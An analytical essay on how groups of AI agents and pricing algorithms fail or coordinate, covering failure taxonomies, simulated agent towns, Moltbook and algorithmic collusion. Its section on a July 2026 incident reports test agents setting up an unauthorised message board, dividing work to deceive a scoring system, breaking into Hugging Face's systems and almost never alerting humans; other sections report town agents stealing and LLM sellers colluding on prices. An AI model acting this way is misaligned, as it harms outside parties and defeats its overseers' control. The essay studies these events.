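In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the records of seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Six experts first read about 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and listed the types of failure they saw. Three of the experts independently labelled small batches and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. OpenAI's language model o1 then labelled all 1,642 records. It agreed fairly well with the experts but missed about 23% of the failures they had marked.

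| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that do not match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

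The individual types of failure do not fit neatly into the categories that attribute 44% of failures to specification and 32% to interaction. Disobeying the specification of a task or role accounts for only 13.3% of failures. The specification category also includes repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, which are common faults of single agents too. The largest type under misalignment, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur within one agent.

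Only two failure types clearly require a second agent: ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information from it (0.8%). Adding failures to ask for clarification, unexpected restarts of a conversation and drifting off the task raises the share to about 19%. Interaction could therefore account for between 3% and 19% of the labels, or more if it also causes some of the other types.

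Labels record what went wrong but may not explain why. In one example, a supervising agent repeatedly failed to log in to a phone app because it used an email address. Another agent had seen that the app required a phone number but did not say so, and the supervisor did not ask. One could blame the second agent for not speaking up, the supervisor for not asking, or the instructions for never telling the agents to share such details. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels for this reason.

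Some failures come from simple formatting mistakes. *MASLab* (2025) examined one system in which a model had to list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. Formatting mistakes caused 22% to 57% of the system's failures, depending on the test.

The shares also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, three of the seven systems supplied more than 80% of the records. When the researchers instead used 30 records from each system, the share for misalignment rose to 36.9% and the share for system design fell to 41.8%.

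Changing a system and measuring the result gives better evidence about causes. In ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. Adding a check of whether the program met its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. The underlying model was the same, so the design had caused some of the failures. But both changes also altered how the agents interacted, so they don't show whether the failures came from the agents' specifications or their interactions. It would help to run a single agent on the same tasks and label its failures the same way, because any type of failure that was equally common with one agent could be explained without reference to a group.

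*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific designs to specific failures in case studies of forecasting. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, the group abandoned a correct minority view. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that an engineer could use a design's specification alone to predict which kind of failure it will produce. If that holds beyond a few cases, such failures would come from interaction but would not be weakly emergent, because they could be foreseen without running the system.

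## Long-running agent societies and the July 2026 incident

Most of the groups described so far worked on one small task, and an experimenter could rerun them with one condition changed. Groups that run for days or weeks have time to build up habits, shared tools and grievances, so collective effects may matter more in them. They are expensive to repeat, and most of the evidence about them comes from observing a single run.

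### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a simulated town that runs continuously for weeks. The town has more than 40 places to visit, live New York weather and news, and a town hall where proposals need 70% approval to pass. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents lose energy over time and have to take certain actions to earn more. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents can break them because their tools include punching, intimidation and arson.

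In May 2026, the company reported on five such towns with ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in their language models.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town ended after about 4 days |
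| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died, after which crime levelled off |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising after 15 days |

The crime totals partly reflect how long each town lasted. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini town lasted 15 days and the Grok town four. Emergence AI suggests that mixing models may have restrained crime, but crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because only three agents were left.

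Some outcomes can be explained by how individual agents behave. The GPT-5 Mini agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive, and a single agent alone in the town might have done the same. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which the company describes as a possible rubber stamp. But ten copies of one model may also favour the same proposals without conforming to one another.

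Emergence AI reports that Claude agents in the mixed town stole and intimidated others, although the Claude-only town recorded no crime. It concludes that safety is a property of the "ecosystem" and not of the model, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Learning is only one possible explanation. An agent robbed by its neighbours has fewer resources and a diary full of thefts, and the same model might steal in that position without having adopted any norm.

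An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a single Claude agent an invented history of being robbed, or by taking away its energy without a crime. If the agent then stole, tests on single agents could have predicted what happened in the mixed town, as long as the testers had thought of the right history. The bias in the naming game also depended on history, since it was absent from an agent's first choice but appeared once the agent had something to remember.

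#### What one run can show

Emergence AI says that it ran each configuration "several times", without giving a count, and that the numbers varied but the general course of each town did not. Its figures all come from a single run that it calls representative for each town.

For a question about how towns of AI agents develop, each run counts as one observation. The 683 crimes in the Gemini town are not independent, because one theft can provoke the next, and neither are its ten agents, which all lived through the same events. If Gemini towns turned violent 70% of the time, three runs would all turn violent about 34% of the time (0.7³), and an experimenter who stopped there could easily conclude that Gemini towns always turn violent.

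The difference between 683 crimes and none is large enough that the models probably behave differently in this setting. The evidence about the mixed town is weaker because probably only a few of its ten agents ran on Claude, and a chance quarrel early on could have shaped everything they did later.

The company also reports "tipping points" at which coordination either takes hold or collapses. Finding such a threshold requires varying a control parameter, such as how fast energy runs down, and seeing where the outcome changes. These towns differed only in their models, which cannot be ordered along such a scale.

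Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, so the company has a commercial interest in how businesses see the risks of AI agents. The company ends its account by arguing that future systems need formally verified safety architectures, which it did not test in the five towns. It says it is not making causal claims about the models, but several of its conclusions read like causal claims.

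### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. An agent's software typically wakes it every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a private language. Many people took this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

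Estimates of the network's size depend on what is counted. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented during the 14 days it analysed. It also reports that when the site claimed 1.5 million agents, security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or about 88 agents per account.

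#### How much of it people prompted

People could influence what appeared on Moltbook, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes it as having no human users in the loop. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Li adds that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent.

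Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time. He divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, which gives zero for perfect regularity. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

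He then looked at who started six of the phenomena that drew the most attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design, and the evidence for the other was mixed.

Timing is an imperfect guide to human influence, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an agent can post irregularly without anyone's help. An agent that woke every four hours and posted at random a quarter of the time would score 0.87, in the ambiguous range. Long gaps can raise the score further. The site went offline for about 44 hours in early February, and an agent with 18 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.5. It would look human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown.

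This also affects Li's main check on his method. After the shutdown, owners had to log their agents back in, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, since agents under close human control should return first. But any agent that posted both before the shutdown and straight after it has the long gap in its record. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional content and the owner's profile, had no significant association with timing. Li interprets them as separate dimensions of human influence, but they do not confirm his classification either.

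The exact shares are therefore uncertain. His more general conclusion has better support because others found similar results by different methods. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

#### Agents that did not respond to one another

Many agents also hardly interacted with one another. Li cites an analysis by Lin and colleagues in which more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates. A thousand agents that post the same text may only have received the same instructions, even though they look like a movement. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

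His own data show the same lack of exchange. Autonomous agents reciprocated comments from other agents 23 times less often than people do in human social networks. Features of an opening post also faded quickly along a chain of replies. In threads that autonomous agents started, these features had a half-life of 0.72 replies, so about 38% remained after one reply, compared with about 30% in threads that people had seeded.

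*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) argues that regularities in activity on Moltbook are signs of emergent collective behaviour. As in human communities, a few posts get most of the engagement, and attention to a post falls roughly as 1/t, where t is its age.

They are weak evidence for it because different processes can produce them. A forum that lists popular posts first gives those posts more readers, and one that lists new posts first makes attention fall as posts age, even if every agent picks at random from the first page it sees. In the first case, agents influence one another through their votes, much as ants do through their trails. But the site's ranking rule would then cause much of the pattern, which would appear whatever the agents wrote.

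Studies of who interacts with whom also need careful reading. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the number of links grows with the number of agents much as it does in human networks. But the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all interactions, and groups of three agents with no contact are more common than expected by chance. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that short paths between most members of a network do not show that the members are socialising, since a few long-range links can create such paths. It leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of human conversation or agents have a different form of social life.

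*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) argues that the network is too sparsely connected for collective behaviour to arise. In its simulations, players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, and their rules stay the same while the connections change. When players interact in groups of three and follow the majority, a norm takes hold abruptly once a threshold is crossed. The paper then compares a critical mass of over 30% with Moltbook's reply rate of 6.5%. The comparison is doubtful, because a reply rate and a critical mass seem to be different quantities, and the simulated players are not language models. Still, the general point fits the other evidence, since there is little feedback when agents rarely answer one another.

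### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI published its own report in August, on the same day as the independent investigation.

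The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, though they did not intend this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Each had a limited budget, and some ran for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

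#### How the board began

The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal service, where an agent could leave text that the others could see. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They coordinated through marks left in a shared place, as termites do when they repair a nest.

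Another such board had appeared about five hours earlier, apparently without the main board's founder knowing of it. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents left similar notes, which grew into a message board. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the old messages, so agents in the new test could not have copied them.

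The agents may still have learned the habit. According to OpenAI, the research model went through training while such a board was in use, and the company had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The board is therefore a poor example of order arising from parts that know nothing about it. It is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues call a knowledge-in system, although nobody at OpenAI meant to teach agents to set up secret boards.

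#### Coordinators and conventions

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task as the founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The second agent then divided the work of deceiving the test's scoring system among hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also passed work on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the second agent.

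No agent stayed in charge of everything. The successor's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became active. The successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that achieved the decisive step in that attack became a main coordinator and assigned other agents to separate lines of work.

Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They could declare themselves the owner of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent announced a countdown to restoring the file and, when no one vetoed the plan, restored it from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the agent for taking over. The system worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead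 because none had arrived.

The origin of personal mailboxes shows how a convention spread. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes a different agent had looked at it and copied it. In its reasoning, that agent described this as adopting a new convention. This is better evidence of influence than anything from Moltbook, because the investigators could see what the agent had read just before it acted.

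#### How agents influenced one another

Agents influenced each other mostly by sharing useful information. When an agent posted a discovery, others reproduced it, improved it and posted the result. The investigators counted about 63,000 messages other than files between 6 and 13 July, of which at least 24,778 (39%) were replies addressed to or signed by a particular agent. On Moltbook, about 6.5% of comments received a reply. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large, probably because agents on the board had something to gain from an answer.

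Agents also put pressure on one another. An agent that had nearly used up its budget could run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but give the others information. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and asked it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned fairness and the value to others, and it appears to have gone ahead.

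Such experiments gave the group information that no member could have got alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scoring works. But an agent could arrange for a message to reach the others on the board after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. They caution that the agents did not achieve their overall goal in the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

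Much of the agents' effort rested on a mistaken belief that the scoring system would read their records and reject any string obtained in an unintended way. They had worked out how to compute the secret strings within hours, and OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have submitted the strings and passed. The belief came from their reading of the test's published description, and posts on the board passed it on to newcomers. Agents did correct other errors on the board. For example, when one agent predicted the timing of a technical fault from very little data, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

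On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it on the board. Participation in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents already active there, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

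Agents occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and no agent did so.

#### The incident and the four markers

Growth on the board looks nonlinear, since a single request led to over a thousand messages within hours. The later growth is harder to interpret because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. It is also unclear whether agents rushed to join the attack because others were joining or because each reacted in the same way to the same news. The investigators had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the scoring system, while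 only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

The case for self-organisation is strong, because OpenAI did not assign the roles or design the conventions. Its strength depends on whether training for collaboration counts as outside control. De Wolf and Holvoet's definition allows outside data but not outside instructions, and training is not clearly either.

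Adaptation is the easiest marker to establish. After an experiment appeared to end one agent's run for good, other agents warned against repeating it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. The underlying models did not change during the test, so the agents adapted through what they wrote and read.

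The board was decentralised in that nobody appointed its coordinators and no single agent directed all the work. Unlike the members of a flock, though, its agents did not all follow the same rule. Some had plans for dozens of others, and De Wolf and Holvoet would not call the planned behaviour emergent. The conventions and the spread of the mistaken belief are better candidates for emergence, since no agent seems to have planned either.

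At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack had produced little of use by then.

#### What the reports leave undecided

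The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. The investigators studied about 1,300 records, which OpenAI had selected mainly because they showed contact with the board or signs of the attack. These records cover over 90% of the activity on the board, but tens of thousands of agents took the test, and most never found the board. Without their records, one cannot tell how often an agent without peers would have tried something similar. At least one agent had shown part of this behavior by itself. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face login whose owner had accidentally made it public.

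It is also uncertain how well organised the agents were. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the activity was. They checked what they could by hand, and the basic counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of what the agents intended.

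OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, could redact non-public information, and excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. That question matters most for determining whether the coordination came from the agents' interactions or from tendencies they already had.

A controlled rerun could help answer this question. An experimenter could give new agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with a working board for some groups and none for others. In a third condition, the board could show messages from an earlier run, so that agents read the same kind of text but got no replies. Repeating each condition many times would show whether coordinators usually appear and how often a group turns to an outside target. The original research model is unlikely to be available, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted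 researchers' access to it.

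## The record from markets run by algorithms

Sellers and traders used automated programs long before language models existed, and those programs respond to one another's prices. Economists have studied the results using simulations, laboratory experiments and records from real markets.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

If two shops sell similar goods, each can usually win customers by charging a little less than the other. The competitive price is the one at which neither shop could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which is higher, would earn the two shops the most in total. They could agree to charge it, which competition law generally forbids. They could also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

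Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude. In each round of their simulation, two programs each chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program knew only the two prices from the previous round and the profit it had earned. Neither was told to collude, and they could not send each other messages.

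The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every situation s, here the last pair of prices, and every price a that it could charge next. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for that situation. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate, and δ is the weight on future profit. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table.

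The term with δ allows a program to learn that a price cut doesn't pay. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a firm earns 0.33 per round at a high price, with future profits worth 6.6 if it continues. Keeping the price is then worth 0.33 + 0.95 × 6.6 = 6.60. A cut might earn 0.37 at once but lead to a price war that reduces the value of future profits to 6.4. The cut is then worth 0.37 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.45, so the firm does better by keeping its price.

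Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is the average profit after learning, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Zero means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 runs of each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout.

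#### Punishment and return

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly designed programs might fail to find the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

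After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment, but would not be expected from a system that was merely drifting back to its usual state. Programs without a memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to the future.

These results satisfy the practical version of Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Calvano and colleagues say that mathematical analysis of such interacting programs seems out of reach, so the researchers had to run the programs. The high prices also depend on the two programs having trained together. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although each program kept everything it had learned. The gain rose again as the new partners adapted to each other.

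#### Slow learning and other objections

The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average to settle with middling settings, which would be about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs before using them. The experiment with new partners weakens the second point, since most of the coordination did not carry over, but the programs adapted in less than a tenth of the original time.

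The results might also depend on the settings. The 10,000 combinations largely rule this out for the two learning parameters, but the market itself also matters. When a firm entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable. The competing programs in the main simulations were also of the same kind, which may make coordination easier.

There is also a dispute over how the programs explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), whose algorithms explore mechanically, by arguing that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion. By that distinction, one of the Calvano team's earlier results deserves caution, because the programs colluded almost perfectly when they started with inflated values for every price and worked through the prices without any random choices.

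### Language-model agents as sellers

Language-model agents don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such agents set prices repeatedly in simulated markets. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the prompt changed prices substantially.

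Fish and colleagues also inserted a concern about price wars into an agent's written reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher afterwards. This experiment is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives after the fact, because it shows that such text can affect the agent's choices.

The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. They tended to lower their prices after a rival did, but an agent that was only imitating its rival would do the same. The forced cuts in the Q-learning study are a clearer test, because imitation alone would not make both sellers go below the forced price.

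Later experiments found that the outcome depends on how many agents compete and how their owners set them up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested "patient" agents, which weight future profits heavily. The table compares its results with those for Q-learning. The two measures have different units, so only the trend down each column is informative.

| Number of sellers | Q-learning: profit gain (Calvano and colleagues) | Patient language-model agents: price above the competitive level (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026)) |
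|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | Not reported | 3% |

Three language-model agents reached higher prices than two, although they took longer to coordinate. Little of the effect remained with five agents. Prices also fell when the agents differed in patience, and sustained coordination broke down when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language-model agents earn high profits against standard learning algorithms. This is compatible with the breakdown in coordination, because an agent can profit without coordinating when its rival is still choosing many prices at random. When all the sellers were language-model agents, some set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level and others to competitive prices. The competitive set-ups gave agents summaries of past prices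 and let them see their rivals' prices.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory each came to specialise in certain goods without communicating directly.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the naming game also applies here, because a language model, unlike a Q-learning program, has been trained on text about price wars and cartels and may have learned the strategy from it. The dependence on set-up does not show that interaction causes the result, because a different summary of past prices could also change what one agent does when its rivals' prices are fixed in advance.

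### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues used this change in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study what happens when real competitors automate their prices.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing at each station. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Comparing adopters directly with their neighbours could mislead, because the two groups might have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

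Assad and colleagues found that after stations adopted the software, margins (price minus costs) rose only at those with local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by judging demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. In their 2020 working paper, they found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. A rise of that size would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10 cents, so the pump price would rise by much less than 28%.

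The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. If they misclassified stations at random, the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. But a station whose new manager changed prices more often and also raised them could look like an adopter, which would exaggerate the effect. Using headquarters' decisions helps here, unless headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time.

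The study also cannot show how the programs kept margins high, because nobody forced a station to cut its price and recorded its rival's response. In another article, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, discuss the possibility that a software company could act as a hub that coordinates the firms using its product. The higher prices would then come at least partly from a common supplier and would be a poor example of decentralised emergence.

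### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also produce a collective effect that none of their owners wants. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value was briefly lost, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices recovered within half an hour.

The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its main findings and adds an analysis of individual trading accounts. Both focus on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

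1. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted protection against a fall in the value of shares it owned.
2. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-mini contracts and sold shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.
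4. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover. By 3:08, the contract was back near its earlier price.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

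#### The feedback between the programs

The selling program sold more when trading volume was high, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 15 seconds before the pause, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The index fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

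A simplified calculation shows how this could become a loop. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts, and each changes hands m times within the minute. That creates 1,000m contracts of volume, so the program sells an extra 90m in the next minute. If m = 2, the extra sales are only 180, and the effect soon dies out. If m is above about 11, each round of sales causes a larger one until the order is complete. This makes m a control parameter in the example, although it was not necessarily above 11 on the day.

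Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the three days before the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Their trading had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the earlier days.

This last finding matters for emergence because a group of components can apparently keep behaving as usual while the market as a whole behaves very differently under changed pressure. But the evidence is only one fitted relationship, and the slower traders called market makers in the study did change how they traded.

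#### The dispute over the cause

In an earlier version of the same study, from 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues reached the harsher-sounding conclusion that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible, since a trader who always sells into a falling market can still deepen the fall. Just before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further.

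The role of the large order is also contested. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex, a market data company, argues that the fund never placed orders for immediate sale and so would have been waiting for buyers at its stated prices. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. They also suggest that the usual link between E-mini and share prices may have broken down. Another group found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash.

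US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete, including on the day of the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. The official report therefore gives an incomplete account of the pressure on the market, but the case does not show that his orders alone would have caused the crash.

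Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had already said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". This seems right. If a crash needs a large order, few buyers and programs that react to one another, removing any one of them might prevent it, so none of them is the sole cause.

### How circuit breakers interrupt the loop

A circuit breaker pauses or slows trading when prices move too far or too fast. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, can form a chain in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. The E-mini safeguard acts when such a chain would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points, or roughly half a percent.

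During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. Stop orders therefore cannot set one another off, and fast traders cannot pass contracts around. Buyers have time to return. The market then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

The pause lasted five seconds, and the fund's program measured volume over a minute, so the pause probably did little to slow the program directly. The recovery more likely came from buyers returning. This was one event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause, so the timing, though striking, doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

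Badly coordinated circuit breakers may also do harm. The New York Stock Exchange had its own "speed bumps", which slowed trading in individual shares. Korsmo (2014) notes that these were several times more frequent than normal that afternoon, and cites a press report that they contributed to the fall. This is plausible, because orders that cannot execute on one exchange may move to another with even fewer buyers. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for a more standardised system of brief halts.

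### What carries over to language-model agents

Several kinds of evidence show that the effect of a pricing program depends on the rival as well as the program. Q-learning programs lost most of their extra profit when they changed partners, coordination failed when language-model agents faced Q-learners, and in German two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. A test of one program against a fixed competitor could have missed the effect in each case.

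The evidence is less consistent about the mechanism. Only the Q-learning simulations clearly show punishment followed by a return to high prices. The simulations and experiments also give different results for how quickly extra competitors weaken collusion. The flash crash left a detailed record of trades, but it was not a controlled experiment.

Language-model agents differ from these programs in ways that could make collective effects easier or harder to produce. Within a few rounds, they can apply what they learned in training, and they can exchange explicit proposals if their owners let them communicate. But changing the wording of the prompt can make the same model compete. A researcher can look up a Q-learning program's response to every possible situation, but not a language-model agent's.

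Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of the market. To test a language-model agent, the authority would also need the agent's instructions, its stored notes and the model version the firm used. Circuit breakers would be harder to apply to such agents. An exchange can monitor a contract's price and halt all trading in it, but agents that work through email, shared files and several companies' software have no common price to monitor and no single operator who can pause them all.

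## What safety researchers infer from complexity theory

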